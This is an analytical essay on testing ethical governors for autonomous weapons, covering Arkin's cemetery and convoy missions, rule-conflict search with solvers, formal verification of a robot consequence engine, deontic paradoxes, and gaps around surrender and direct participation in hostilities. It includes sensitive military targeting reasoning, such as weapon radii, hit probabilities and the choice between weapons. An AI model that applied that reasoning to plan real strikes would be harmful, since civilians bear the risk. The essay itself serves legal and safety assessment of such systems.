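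The published account also omits the arithmetic that links the estimate to the table. It does not specify how many deaths count as low, medium or high, or how the program combines building damage with civilian deaths. It is also unclear whether enemy casualties count toward carnage. If they do, the estimator will rank a strike that kills fewer soldiers above one that kills more, even when both would destroy the target.

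The outline of the search also has a smaller problem. It records the lowest carnage found, but then compares the limit with "carnage", which at that point would be the figure for the last position examined. This may be loose wording in a summary. If the code does the same, the governor could reject a weapon that has an acceptable position because a worse one came last. It could not approve a weapon that has no acceptable position, since a tolerable last figure means the last position is acceptable. An assessor with access to the code could check this in a few minutes.

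### The funeral in the cemetery

One of the two missions is based on a real event. According to CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban*, the US military considered bombing more than 100 Taliban fighters in southern Afghanistan in July 2006. It decided against the attack after determining that they were in a cemetery, probably holding a funeral for men killed earlier that day.

In the simulation, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a kill zone, and the controller proposes to attack them. The evidence generator posts statements that the target is inside the zone, that its identification is good enough, that it is a group of soldiers and that it is near a cultural landmark. The last statement makes the landmark prohibition true, because the program counts a cemetery as a landmark. The interpreter blocks the attack and the permitter stops it. The process ends before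 the governor checks obligations or chooses a weapon.

None of the published statements mentions the funeral. If the same soldiers had buried their dead in an open field, the landmark rule would not have applied, and the governor would then have checked whether its orders required the attack. The mission therefore tests a rule about places, not how the governor would treat mourners.

Arkin and colleagues used the same scenario to test the responsibility advisor, the component that briefs operators, and treated the real event as "ground truth", a known correct answer. The event cannot support that, because although it establishes what the commanders did, CBS News's account leaves open why they did it. NBC News, which published the photograph, attributed the decision to rules of engagement that barred attacks on cemeteries. The military's statement gave no reason, and defence officials had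 said repeatedly that they could not promise to avoid such sites every time. The case is therefore better evidence for a ban on attacking landmarks as an order for that campaign than as a law of war.

The designers also knew the answer before they encoded the rule. A correct result confirms that the program follows the rule as written, which is worth checking, but an unfamiliar case would be a harder test.

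### The convoy near the hospital

In the other mission, the convoy stands between a hospital to the west, an apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. The interpreter finds no true prohibition but finds a true obligation, the order to engage enemy convoys, and passes the attack to the estimator.

The estimator evaluates release positions for the GBU-12. It rejects positions from which the bomb would damage the hospital, because damaging a hospital is prohibited. It also rejects positions from which the bomb would damage the apartment building, because the convoy is not important enough to justify so many casualties. If the convoy were a level 5 target, the apartment building would lose this protection, but the hospital would still be protected. The estimator eventually finds a position that spares both buildings, and the governor permits the attack even though the taxi's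 occupants may die.

The report describes the convoy's importance in two ways. Military necessity for targets in the area is "relatively low", at level 2, in the set-up, but "moderate" in the account of this mission. The verdict may depend on which is correct. If the estimator rates the deaths in the taxi as low collateral damage, the attack is permissible at level 2 or above. If it rates them as medium, the attack is forbidden at level 2 and permissible at level 3. The report doesn't give the rating, so readers can't check the verdict against the group's table.

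The choice of bomb is also open to question. The estimator minimises harm for one weapon at a time and stops at the first weapon with a tolerable position. Since the GBU-12 had one, the algorithm never tried the Hellfires, even though their radius for civilian casualties is 20 feet, compared with 2,000 for the bomb, and the area they endanger is 10,000 times smaller. If each missile has an independent 20% chance of destroying the convoy, four have a 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%, chance, compared with 90% for one bomb. A commander might reasonably prefer the bomb if the convoy posed an urgent threat, but this convoy was a low or moderate priority. The legal duty of precautions requires a planner to compare the weapons before accepting the taxi's loss, and the algorithm has no step for this comparison.

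The governor also does not consider waiting, because its estimator varies the weapon and the release position but not the time of the attack. A parked taxi may drive away in a few minutes, and a convoy may move to an area with fewer people. A human planner who ignored both possibilities would have trouble showing that the deaths were unavoidable.

With the invented radii, the residents of the apartment building may also be in danger. The bomb has to land within 1,000 feet of the convoy to destroy it, and more than 2,000 feet from the residents to keep them outside the radius for civilian casualties. Both are possible only if the building is more than 1,000 feet from the convoy, and the report gives no distances. If the building is closer, every release position that would destroy the convoy puts the residents inside the danger area, and the estimator can leave them out of its count only by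 assuming that the walls will protect them. The report describes a check for structural damage to the building but names only the taxi's occupants as possible dead.

### How much of the program the missions tested

The two missions exercised only some of the paths through the algorithms.

| Path | Cemetery | Convoy |
|---|---|---|
| The identification falls below the certainty threshold | No | No |
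| A prohibition blocks the attack outright | Yes | No |
| The target has surrendered or is wounded | No | No |
| No obligation applies | No | No |
| The estimator rejects some release positions | No | Yes |
| The estimator turns to a less effective weapon | No | No |
| No weapon has a tolerable position | No | No |
| The attack goes ahead | No | Yes |

Arkin's 2009 book describes other scenarios, so an assessor should look there for the missing paths before concluding that the group never tried them. The path for poorly identified targets deserves particular attention because in both missions the targets were enemy forces and the simulator let the aircraft identify them confidently. The group stated that it was assuming accurate identification. In 2012 Arkin and colleagues wrote that such accuracy was beyond the state of the art in most situations, though they expected machines to surpass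 people at identification eventually.

Two missions are too few to estimate the governor's error rate, even on the paths they cover. If an assessor drew two cases at random and the governor decided both correctly, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate would still be 1 − √0.05, or about 78%. Even that limit does not apply here, because the group chose its cases to demonstrate the governor. Only the cemetery case comes with a decision from outside the project. The report cites no lawyer or commander who judged the attack on the convoy.

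The demonstration shows that the design can work as software. A component outside the controller stopped one attack, changed another, and identified the constraint behind the refusal. Arkin claimed little more than this in his final report to the Army, where he presented the scenarios as a way to evaluate feasibility. That report lists the governor paper as a manuscript, separately from the project's peer-reviewed publications. Arkin and colleagues described their constraints as a proof of concept that might not capture everything a battlefield requires. The 2007 design report called the project's first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision", in a passage Schneier quoted in his blog post *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that researchers who hand in such a project get "little or no feedback" from the Department of Defense, so the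 group's own tests remain the main evidence.

### The scenario added in 2012

The 2012 paper contains no new test of the governor. It repeats the cemetery mission and refers readers to Arkin's book for the other missions. Because the same cemetery case appears in the governor report, the responsibility advisor report and the 2012 paper, an assessor should count it once.

The paper describes a scenario for the ethical adaptor, the component that restricts the robot's weapons after a strike does more harm than expected. The scenario is relevant to the governor because it begins with a mistake by the governor's estimator. An unmanned helicopter carrying guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun patrols between two kill zones. It attacks an enemy unit with a bomb after the estimator predicts no civilian casualties and no excessive damage to buildings. Ground forces then find two dead civilians,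 and the robot observes severe damage to a nearby civilian building.

The adaptor then works out how far its guilt value should rise:

Guilt = a × (σ₁β₁ + σ₂β₂ + σ₃β₃ + σ₄β₄)

Each β measures one kind of harm and each σ is its weight. Friendly casualties have infinite weight, and each civilian casualty has a weight of 1. Each step by which the estimator underestimated civilian casualties has a weight of 50, and each step by which it underestimated structural damage has a weight of 25. The factor a, which is 0.75 here, falls as the mission becomes more important. The result is 0.75 × (0 × ∞ + 2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75. This calculation treats 0 × ∞ as zero, but standard computer arithmetic returns "not a number", so a programmer would need to handle that case separately.

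A guilt value of 57.75 is above the limit for bombs, so the adaptor disables them. The helicopter attacks its next target with Hellfires and again kills more civilians than predicted. Guilt reaches its maximum of 100, and the adaptor disables every weapon until an operator overrides it or a review takes place after the mission.

The group set all these values arbitrarily, so the scenario does not show how often the estimator would be wrong. It does show that the governor can follow both algorithms correctly and still approve a strike that causes civilian deaths it did not predict. The adaptor then limits the damage from later errors, but its automatic check responds only when the harm exceeds the forecast. In the convoy mission, the governor predicted that the taxi's occupants might die, so if they did, the adaptor would leave the aircraft's weapons available unless an operator criticised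 the strike.

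## Testing consistency

An assessor has to test a governor separately for two kinds of contradiction. A *rule conflict* exists when, given the same facts, the rules both require and prohibit an attack. A *verdict conflict* exists when the governor, given the same facts twice, permits the attack once and blocks it the other time. Only a verdict conflict breaches the consistency criterion. A rule set can contain hundreds of rule conflicts and still produce one verdict in every case, provided that the program has a fixed way to settle them. An assessor should still look for rule conflicts, because in each one a rule overrides another, and the people who wrote the rules may not know it.

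### A convoy beside a museum

Suppose a commander orders a drone to engage enemy convoys, and the drone's long-term memory contains the landmark rule. D means that the drone has identified its target with enough certainty, V that the target is a convoy of vehicles, and L that the target is near a cultural landmark. The obligation is o = D ∧ V and the prohibition is f = D ∧ L. The table covers every case in which D is true.

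| V | L | Obligation o | Prohibition f | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True | The governor blocks the attack |
| True | False | True | False | The governor looks for a weapon and a release position |
| False | True | False | True | The governor blocks the attack |
| False | False | False | False | The governor holds fire, because no order applies |

The rules conflict in the top row, where the convoy is beside a museum. To detect this, a programmer should test whether o ∧ f can be true, which it can when D, V and L are all true. A programmer can easily miss the conflict by having a computer check the rules for contradiction instead. If A means "the drone attacks", the rules are (D ∧ V) → A and (D ∧ L) → ¬A, and the check finds no contradiction because both can be true together, for example over an empty desert where neither rule applies.

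The verdict is still unique because the prototype tests prohibitions first. It continues when D ∧ ¬f ∧ o is true. Here that condition reduces to D ∧ V ∧ ¬L, which has exactly one value in each row. A governor that tested obligations first would use D ∧ V and attack the convoy beside the museum. Its verdicts would be just as consistent, so a consistency test cannot show which order is right.

### Testing the verdicts

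A program normally gives the same output for the same input, so a verdict conflict usually comes from something the formula leaves out:

- The program stops at the first rule that applies, and the database returns the rules in a different order after an update.
- The evidence generator changes the blackboard while the interpreter is reading it, so the verdict depends on a mixture of old and new facts.
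- The search for a release position succeeds on an idle processor but runs out of time on a busy one.
- The ethical adaptor has restricted a weapon since the last test.

For a small governor, an assessor can test every possible input to the constraint interpreter. If the blackboard holds 20 true-or-false statements, there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, which take about 17 minutes to test at one millisecond each. The assessor can then shuffle the rules, reset the adaptor, repeat the run and compare the verdicts. The search for a weapon needs separate tests because its inputs include distances and numbers of people, which have too many possible values to test them all.

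A weapon with more than one governor also needs a rule for combining their verdicts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for running legal rules as software, would let a military designate classes of engagement in which several officers each have a separately administered check. The system authorises force only if every check allows it, so the weapon receives one answer even though the checks may disagree. The proposal leaves its application to lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

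### Searching for rule conflicts

A satisfiability solver can search for rule conflicts. Given a logical formula, this program either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. The procedure has five steps.

1. List the active rules and pair every obligation with every prohibition. Five obligations and 40 prohibitions make 200 pairs.
2. Write down the background facts B that limit what can happen, such as "no target is both a tank and an ambulance".
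3. For each pair, ask the solver whether o ∧ f ∧ B can be true. If it can, keep the facts that the solver returns as a test case.
4. Record which rule prevails, why, and who decided. Then run the test case through the governor to check that the code follows the record.
5. Repeat the search whenever anyone changes the orders, an activity flag or the background facts.

The table shows what the record might contain for a mission with orders to engage convoys and tanks.

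| Pair | Facts that make both rules true | Entry in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Convoy order and landmark ban | A convoy stops beside a museum | The ban prevails, and the commander accepts that such convoys will escape |
| Convoy order and ban on attacks outside the kill zones | A convoy is outside both zones | The ban prevails, because the order was meant only for the zones |
| Convoy order and ambulance ban | An ambulance is travelling with the convoy | The ban protects the ambulance, and a lawyer must decide how to treat the lorries beside it |
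| Tank order and ambulance ban | None, given B | No conflict |

Without the background fact, the solver would report the last pair as a conflict. A wrong background fact is more dangerous. If someone writes that ambulances never travel in convoys, the solver will report the third pair as safe.

Checking pairs of rules is enough for the prototype because every prohibition forbids lethal force and every obligation requires it, so any conflict involves a pair made up of one prohibition and one obligation. When rules cover several kinds of action, larger groups must be checked too. Suppose one rule requires the drone to attack convoys, another forbids attacks without a radio warning, and a third forbids radio transmissions. The drone can obey any two of these rules, but not all three when it meets a convoy.

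Researchers have built tools that check for this kind of problem in SLEEC rules, which express social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements in the form "when this happens, do that". *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) describes two complementary methods. One uses process algebra, a mathematical notation for sequences of events, to look for timing problems between pairs of rules, and the other uses logic to examine the whole rule set.

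*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) presents a tool that uses the logical method. The tool distinguishes vacuous conflicts, in which triggering a rule always leads to a violation, from situational conflicts, which arise only in some circumstances. In one example, two rules conflict if a smoke alarm is sounding and a person is on the floor but has not agreed to a call to the emergency services. For a governor with the landmark rule, an order to engage enemy soldiers inside a cemetery would create a vacuous conflict, because the governor would refuse every attack the order demands. The commander should learn about this conflict before the aircraft takes off.

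Rules that look compatible can also conflict because of their timing. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) gives the example of a rule that requires a machine to open a curtain within 40 minutes. Ten minutes later, another rule forbids opening it for 30 minutes, which is all the time left. Checking the rules at a single moment would miss this conflict, so the assessor has to search over sequences of events.

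Changing the rules in the middle of a task can create a conflict. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), a robot is monitoring a patient outdoors when a new consent setting forbids the monitoring. Stopping would violate the robot's monitoring goal and continuing would violate the new setting, so the controller gets stuck. A governor could face the same problem if a new order forbids an attack while the aircraft is still guiding a laser-guided bomb to its target. The record should state whether the aircraft must steer the bomb away and, if so, where.

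### Verifying a governor that predicts outcomes

Testing individual cases can reveal faults, but it can prove there are none only if the tests cover every case. Formal verification aims to prove that a system has a stated property. In its most common form, model checking, a program explores every state that the system, or a simplified model of it, can reach and reports whether the property always holds.

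In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), Dennis, Fisher and Winfield applied model checking to a different kind of governor from Arkin's. This governor, a "consequence engine" built by Alan Winfield's group in Bristol, simulates each action open to a robot and compares the predicted results. In the group's experiments, a small robot drove towards a goal near a hole while other robots, playing humans, headed for the hole. The robot could save a "human" by moving into its path and making it turn away. It succeeded every time with one human. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

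Physical space has too many states to check exhaustively, so Dennis and her co-authors rebuilt the case as a Java program on a five-by-five grid. The hole was in the centre, and the robot and two humans started in a column along one side. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The engine predicted the outcomes of each move for the humans and the robot. It kept the moves that were best for the humans, then narrowed these to the ones best for the robot. The robot then chose the remaining move that took it closest to its goal.

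The model checker gave these results:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| The robot always reaches its goal | Proved |
| No human ever falls into the hole | Not proved, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and a human |
| If the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to that human, the human does not fall | Proved for each human |

A second tool calculated that human 1 never fell, but human 2 fell with a probability of 0.71875. The robot's first move always took it to the far corner, the closest safe square to its goal. Whenever both humans then needed help, the hole was between the robot and human 2, so the property about safe paths did not apply to human 2. The governor met its specification even though human 2 usually fell. When a property holds, an assessor therefore also needs to check how often its conditions are true.

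The team also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could lead to any combination of four outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision, and the robot in a collision. Each action has 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of outcomes, so the four actions together have 16⁴ = 65,536 combinations. The checker covered all of them and proved that the engine selects an action that puts a human in the hole only if every other action does too. If the selected action puts the robot in the hole, every other action either does the same or harms a human. This confirmed that the engine followed the intended order of priorities.

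The proof does not automatically extend to larger groups. The engine adds up the harm to all humans, and Winfield's original description scores a fall as 10 and a collision as 4. With those scores, three collisions total 12, so the engine would let one person fall into the hole to avoid bumping into three others. The isolated check could not reveal this because its outcomes did not include how many people each action harmed.

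Dennis and colleagues acknowledged other limits. The engine judges an outcome as equally bad in every context, and it looks only one action ahead, so it may choose a move that leaves only unethical moves afterwards. People outside the system must also supply its priorities. Dennis and Fisher (2018) pointed out in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* that the physical robots had used weighted scores, which the 2015 version replaced with logical comparisons. The proof therefore covers the rebuilt engine, not the code that ran on the robots.

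A similar check of Arkin's governor could try to prove that the lethality permitter never releases a weapon while an active prohibition is true, and that the order in which the program reads the rules never changes the decision. The checker would have to treat the sensor data as arbitrary input, as Dennis and her co-authors treated the outcomes of the four actions.

### Later verification work

Dennis and Fisher also studied an unmanned aircraft that had to choose a plan in an emergency. Its designers ranked the ethical principles and the rules of the air that a plan might violate. According to *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024), the model checker confirmed, among other things, that the aircraft would land on a public road only if no empty field was available. Assessors want properties like this because they link a priority to a choice that a pilot or lawyer can judge.

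Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, modelled an unmanned aircraft taking off from an airport with between 3 and 40 obstacles. They labelled actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and used a model checker to answer six questions, each in less than 120 milliseconds. The speed is encouraging, but the questions do little to test consistency. Five of the six are about whether some path exists, such as one on which the aircraft takes off. Finding such a path does not rule out another on which the aircraft breaks a rule. The method also removes forbidden transitions while building the model, so the result depends on whether the designers labelled the actions correctly. Ghosh and Smith's 2026 follow-up adds changes of context and several vehicles.

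*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a system that enforces ethical rules while a robot runs and can accept new rules without stopping. Before deployment, an automatic review checks the model for inconsistent updates, in which two rules assign different values to the same variable at once, and for dead rules, which nothing can trigger. For a governor, this review would have to be repeated after each rule change, because an update during operation could introduce faults that the original review had ruled out.

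In recent work for DARPA, the US military's research agency, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues take a different approach. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems* proposes simulating many variants of a mission and scoring the weapon's legal and ethical performance in each, again using the example of the convoy near the hospital. They write that they cannot directly prove that a weapon acts ethically, so they break that claim into smaller ones until each has observable evidence. Simulation can include noisy sensors and moving civilians, which a small formal model leaves out, but it covers only the variants that somebody generates. An assessor could use a solver or model checker for the rules and simulation for everything that supplies their inputs.

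### Conflicts that a priority order hides

One objection is that law and ethics contain real conflicts, which a priority order only hides. Suppose a force has orders to protect a village, and gunmen are shooting at the villagers from beside a shrine. A governor that tests prohibitions first will hold fire because of the shrine, and villagers may die. The governor gives a single verdict, but the force still has a duty to protect the villagers.

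In some cases the law determines which rule takes priority. An order to attack civilians has no legal force, so it creates no duty that could conflict with the prohibition. *Rightful Machines* goes further, arguing from Kant that a legal system must be consistent and that legislatures and courts exist partly to make it so. Those institutions must then resolve the dilemmas that ethics leaves open. However, the argument does not cover the village if the ban near shrines comes from the rules of engagement. In that case the same commander may have issued both the order and the ban, and no law determines which should prevail. The commander has to decide, and the search for rule conflicts should raise the question before the mission.

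A governor can also resolve a conflict and still report it. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) describes a small program that counts the rules each action violates at each priority level, starting with the highest. It selects the action with fewer violations at the first level where the counts differ. Suppose the landmark ban has priority 100 and the convoy order has priority 50. Attacking violates the ban and holding fire violates the order, so the program selects holding fire, but its output still records the violation of the order. If two actions violate the same number of rules at every level, the program reports the choice as undecided instead of picking one arbitrarily.

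Arkin's prototype keeps less information because it skips the obligations once a ban applies, so its report does not show that the refusal left an order unfulfilled. Checking both bans and obligations every time would fix this without changing any verdict. Commanders could also see from the log how often two of their rules conflict.

Another complaint is that the prototype mixes two moral theories, since its prohibitions come from duties while its estimator adds up harm. If 100 lives depended on a strike that would damage a hospital, a pure calculation of consequences might permit the strike, but the prohibition would rule it out. The two parts never conflict, though, because the estimator ranks only the options that the prohibitions allow. The partial ordering in the laws of war works the same way. Duties and calculations can also be combined in a single logic. *Formal Ethical Obligations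 in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) presents one in which an agent's obligations depend on the expected value of its actions. The mixture is therefore consistent, but people can still object to where the designers drew the line between banned harm and harm that the estimator may weigh.

### Duties that depend on a breach

A governor that uses standard deontic logic has a problem with duties that apply only after another duty has failed. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm described this problem in 1963. In a military version, a means "the aircraft attacks the depot", w means "the aircraft warns the residents", and O means "it is obligatory that".

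1. O(¬a): the aircraft must not attack the depot.
2. O(¬a → ¬w): it must be the case that, if the aircraft does not attack, it does not warn the residents, since a false alarm would cause panic.
3. a → O(w): if it does attack, it must warn them.
4. a: it attacks.

These four sentences are inconsistent in standard deontic logic, although a sensible officer could accept them all. Sentences 1 and 2 imply O(¬w), that the aircraft must not warn, while 3 and 4 imply O(w), that it must. The logic treats this conflict as a contradiction, from which anything follows in this logic, so a governor that reasoned this way could derive any verdict.

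Rewriting sentence 2 or sentence 3 can remove the contradiction, but it makes the rewritten rule redundant. If sentence 2 becomes ¬a → O(¬w), it follows from sentence 4, because a conditional with a false first half counts as true. If sentence 3 becomes O(a → w), it follows from sentence 1.

Arkin's prototype avoids the paradox because its propositional formulas contain no duties. But this means its obligations can require only lethal force, so the prototype cannot represent a duty to warn residents or call an ambulance after an unlawful strike.

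A designer who needs such duties can use a non-monotonic logic, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. The fact that the aircraft is attacking would cancel the duty to stay silent. *Rightful Machines* suggests such logics for conflicts of obligation. However, these logics make testing harder, because a new rule can cancel conclusions that an assessor has already checked. *Deontological Machine Ethics* (Powers, 2005) lists non-monotonic inference among the challenges for rule-based machines.

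Another option is to attach duties to actions. *Deontic Action Logics* (2025) contrasts systems that do this with standard deontic logic, which attaches duties to statements about the world. Action-based systems suit a governor, which judges actions, but using one does not guarantee that the paradox will disappear. An assessor can give the four sentences to any proposed system and check whether it derives contradictory duties.

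### The same scene with different data

Consistency is defined in terms of the facts the governor receives, but commanders and civilians care about the scene itself. Two drones may see the same lorry from different angles and receive different data. Suppose the certainty threshold is 0.80, and repeated looks at the lorry give normally distributed certainties with a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.04. About 69% of looks will pass the threshold, so two independent looks will give different results about 43% of the time (2 × 0.69 × 0.31), even though the governor gives the same result for the same data.

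Repeated proposals make this worse. The prototype evaluates the evidence afresh each time the controller proposes an attack, and one approval is enough to fire. If a lorry full of farm workers has a 1% chance of being mistaken for a military vehicle on each look, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 independent looks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Successive images from one camera resemble each other, so the real figure would probably be lower, but a governor that doesn't take its earlier refusals into account still has many chances to approve an attack by mistake. Designers can reduce the risk by requiring several looks to agree, or by raising the threshold for approval after a refusal.

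An assessor should therefore report how often the verdict changes between different views of the same scene, as well as the result for identical data. The variants in the DARPA work could provide these views if they keep the scene fixed and change the angle, light and sensor noise.

A governor with stable verdicts may still be consistently wrong, as one that always refuses would be. Powers warned that a consistency test may only forbid obvious contradictions. A rule that permits attacks on every lorry contains none. Formal proof has the same limit, since a correct reasoner can still choose badly if its model of the world is wrong, as Drechsler and Plump note. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) makes a similar point about unmanned aircraft, for which a proof means little unless the model faithfully represents the real vehicle.

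Consistency is worth testing first because the results for the other criteria depend on it. If a governor can permit an attack in one run and block it in another with the same data, a single comparison with a panel of lawyers cannot show whether its decisions match theirs.

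## Testing completeness

A claim that a governor is complete can mean three different things, and an assessor should test each one separately.

- **Verdict coverage.** The governor returns some verdict in every situation.
- **Rule coverage.** Its constraints include every law and order that bears on the mission.
- **Fact coverage.** It can represent every fact that would change a qualified person's judgement.

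Suppose a drone has orders to engage convoys and finds a line of enemy lorries carrying only wounded soldiers to a hospital. The laws of war protect such transports. If the governor returns any verdict, it has verdict coverage for this case. If its rules omit the protection for medical transports, it lacks rule coverage. If the rule is there but the software cannot record what the lorries are carrying, the governor lacks fact coverage, and the rule will never apply.

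### Refusal by default

Refusal by default, the rule that no lethal force is allowed in a situation the constraints do not cover, is enough to guarantee verdict coverage. The prototype sends an attack to the weapon search when there is an identified target, no prohibition is true and at least one obligation is true. This condition is always either true or false, and the governor holds fire if it is false. If it is true, the search either succeeds or fails, and the governor also holds fire if the search fails. The search must end, so the program must choose from a finite set of release positions, such as points on a grid.

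This argument works even for a governor with no constraints, which refuses every attack because no obligation is ever true.

The prototype's default also works in only one direction. The table shows what happens to the attack on the medical lorries when different items are missing.

| Missing item | Effect on the formula | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The order to engage convoys | No obligation is true | Refuse |
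| The ban on attacking medical transports | The other prohibitions are false and the convoy order is true | Proceed to the weapon search |
| Any statement about what the lorries carry | The ban is false if the program reads a missing statement as false | Proceed to the weapon search |

The governor therefore refuses when an order is missing, but a missing prohibition makes it more permissive. The last row depends on what value a term takes when the blackboard holds no statement about it, which the published design doesn't specify. Many logic programs treat anything they cannot establish as false, a convention called the closed-world assumption. This is safe for "the target is an enemy convoy", but dangerous for "the lorries carry wounded", because the governor could then permit an attack on them.

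A designer can fix this with a third truth value, "unknown". In Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic, the negation of an unknown statement is unknown, and so is the conjunction of an unknown statement with a true one. If the governor permits an attack only when the whole formula is true, a prohibition whose truth value is unknown blocks the attack. The governor would therefore refuse more attacks. If each of 40 prohibitions were unknown 2% of the time, independently of the others, it would refuse 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%, of the attacks it would otherwise permit.

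Unknown values do not help when the prohibition itself is missing, but the designer can add a condition E to the formula that is true only in the kinds of situation for which lawyers have reviewed the rule set. E might require open country, regular enemy forces and no town within two kilometres. The prototype's kill zones partly serve this purpose by limiting attacks to marked areas, but marking an area does not show that anyone checked the rules against what might turn up inside it. E can also use only facts that the software can represent, and a wedding party in open country could satisfy every condition in the example.

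### Measuring coverage

To measure rule and fact coverage, an assessor needs cases whose answers do not come from the governor's own rules. The procedure has five steps.

1. List the facts that the software can represent: every statement the evidence generator can post and every quantity the estimator uses, such as the number of people in a building.
2. Generate scenarios by combining these facts, and delete impossible combinations.
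3. Add cases from military law training, with all the details their writers included.
4. Ask military lawyers and officers which rules decide each case and whether the orders require an attack. Do not show them the encoded constraints.
5. Run the cases through the governor and sort the results by cause.

A computer can run all of the roughly one million combinations of 20 true-or-false statements, but lawyers can't review that many scenarios. The assessor can instead choose a small set that contains every combination of values for every pair of statements. For 20 statements, eight scenarios are enough if every combination is possible. Finding gaps that depend on three or more statements requires a larger set.

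Scenarios generated from the software's list of facts can reveal missing rules but not missing facts. Training cases written for people can reveal both, because they aren't limited to that list. One check is to look for two cases that the lawyers decide differently but the software encodes identically. The governor's verdict depends only on the encoding, so it must give both cases the same verdict. Suppose one man is burying a bomb beside a road and another is mending a water pipe, and the software records both as "person digging near a road". At least one verdict will be wrong, and no additional rule can correct it until the software can record what each man is putting in the ground.

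The following results are invented. They show how an assessor might sort 80 training cases.

| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| Refused under a prohibition that the lawyers also cited | 34 |
| Refused because no order applied, as the commander intended | 12 |
| Refused because the encoder left out an order | 6 |
| Permitted, with no relevant rule missing | 18 |
| Permitted because the encoder left out a prohibition | 4 |
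| Decided without a fact that the lawyers considered decisive | 6 |

Verdict coverage is 100%. Missing rules caused six of the 52 refusals in the first three rows, or about 12%. An assessor who counted only those refusals would find six of the 16 gaps and miss the four cases in which the governor permitted an attack that a missing rule would have forbidden. The officers' answers also matter because, although the prototype reports which constraints were unsatisfied, it would refuse for lack of an obligation whether the encoder forgot an order or the commander never gave one.

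The results also help to estimate the chance that the next case will reveal a new kind of gap. If eight kinds appeared exactly once in the 80 cases, that chance is about 8/80, or 10%, by the Good–Turing method, which statisticians use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. The estimate applies to more cases from the same source. It is not the rate at which gaps would appear on a mission, because training cases over-represent difficult situations.

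### A civilian who fights for a time

The First Additional Protocol protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". According to guidance the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) published in 2009, that time includes preparing for a specific hostile act, travelling to it and returning. Under the same guidance, members of an organised armed group whose continuing role is to fight remain targetable between attacks.

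The table compares the guidance with two simple designs, using the example of a shopkeeper who fires a rocket one morning. One design identifies a fighter only by a visible weapon and has no memory. The other keeps the shopkeeper labelled a "combatant" for the rest of the day.

| Time | What he does | Under the ICRC guidance | No memory | Label kept all day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | Serves customers | Protected | Not a target | Not a target |
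| 10:00 | Carries a launcher to a field to fire it | Targetable | Target | Target |
| 10:20 | Fires | Targetable | Target | Target |
| 10:40 | Hides the launcher and walks back | Targetable | Not a target | Target |
| 14:00 | Serves customers | Protected, unless he has a continuing combat role in an armed group | Not a target | Target |

The design without memory makes a cautious mistake at 10:40, and the design with the lasting label may permit an unlawful killing at 14:00. Neither can represent membership of an armed group, which decides the 14:00 case. A camera is unlikely to establish membership, so the governor would need a statement from intelligence, with a date and a rule for when it expires. It would need a separate statement for current direct participation, because a single label such as "combatant" does not distinguish the two grounds for attack.

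Some states and scholars dispute the guidance, particularly the protection it gives to civilians who fight repeatedly without joining a group. An assessor should therefore check which interpretation the governor's lawyers adopted before counting the 14:00 case as a gap.

### An ambiguous surrender

The Protocol protects people who clearly express an intention to surrender, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. It also protects anyone the attacker should recognise, in the circumstances, as out of the fight. Suppose four soldiers leave a trench. Two raise their hands, though one of them still has a rifle on his back. The third waves a pale cloth, and the fourth runs towards some trees.

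The prototype's vocabulary includes a "muster", a group of enemy soldiers, as a single target. If the software records one statement about surrender for the whole group, it has to treat a soldier who is running the same way as soldiers with their hands raised. It needs a separate record for each person to apply the law.

Even with separate records, the certainty threshold can endanger the people it should protect. A high threshold makes attacks harder when applied to identifying targets, but easier when applied to detecting surrender. With a threshold of 0.8, a gesture that is 60% likely to be a surrender produces no statement that the man is surrendering, so the ban on attacking people who surrender isn't triggered and the governor may permit the shot. Facts that protect people therefore need a low threshold. At 0.2, the same gesture would block the attack while the drone looked again.

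A low threshold gives enemy soldiers a reason to fake surrender. The Protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by feigning surrender, but some fighters will break that rule. An uncrewed aircraft can often wait safely, because a false surrender endangers no crew. If friendly infantry are 50 metres from the trench, waiting could get them killed, so the governor would also need to represent their position.

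### Attacks that are excessive together

Arkin conceded in his 2007 design report that a sequence of actions may be unethical even when no single action in it is, and left the problem for later work. The prototype evaluates each proposed attack separately, so it has no check on their combined effect.

Suppose five enemy lorries are carrying supplies along a road through villages. Lawyers would accept up to three civilian deaths for a single lorry and up to six for the whole column. Each strike is likely to kill two civilians, which is within the limit for one lorry, but all five strikes together would likely kill ten, which is over the limit for the column.

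The law does not settle every such case. The treaty rule on proportionality refers to "an attack", and several states declared when they ratified the Protocol that they would assess the advantage from an attack as a whole, not from its isolated parts. If the five strikes are one attack, the assessor has to compare ten deaths with the value of destroying the column. If they are five attacks, each needs its own comparison, and the value of each depends on what earlier strikes achieved. Once the column can no longer deliver enough supplies to matter, destroying another lorry may not bring enough advantage to justify even one death.

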